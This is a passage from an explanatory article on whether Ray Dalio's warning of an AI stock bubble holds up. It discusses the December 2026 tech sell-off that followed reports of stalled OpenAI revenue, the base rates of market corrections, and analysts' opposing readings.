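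Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributed the fall of 4 December to news that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. The software company Oracle, which builds data centres for AI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. AMD and Broadcom each closed about 8% down, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Senators had questioned Nvidia's Huang the day before about advanced chips that ended up in China, and the company was reportedly about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

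The losses had not yet caused the recession that Dalio says usually follows. In a University of Michigan survey in November, people with the largest shareholdings said their finances had worsened, which is how he expects the damage to begin. American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month, yet unemployment fell slightly to 4%, partly because people had stopped looking for work.

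### Why it is too early to judge him

Four months is too short a period to confirm or refute Dalio's warning. On 4 December the S&P 500 was 1.9% lower than on the day of the podcast, when AI shares made large gains, but only 0.3% lower than on the day before. The size of the decline depends too much on a single day's trading to be evidence for either side.

A fall of more than 10% is not unusual either. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade counted 15 such corrections from record highs since 1983, or about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a correction in any four months is roughly one in nine, even without a bubble. Five of the 15 grew into bear markets, with losses of at least 20%.

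Market watchers disagreed about which kind this was. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, said in November that the bubble was popping and had "much further to go". Dan Ives, who had argued in 2025 that the boom was far from over, compared the fall with those of March 2020 and April 2025, which the market soon recovered from. The rebound in late November does not show that Ives was right, because the Nasdaq had rallies of more than 30% during the dot-com crash and then kept falling.

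Dalio's prediction of low returns will take even longer to test. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,540 when he made the prediction on 20 November 2025, and the index had gained almost 12% by 4 December 2026. If it then rose by only 1% a year until November 2035, its gain over the decade would average 2% a year before dividends, and he would have been right.
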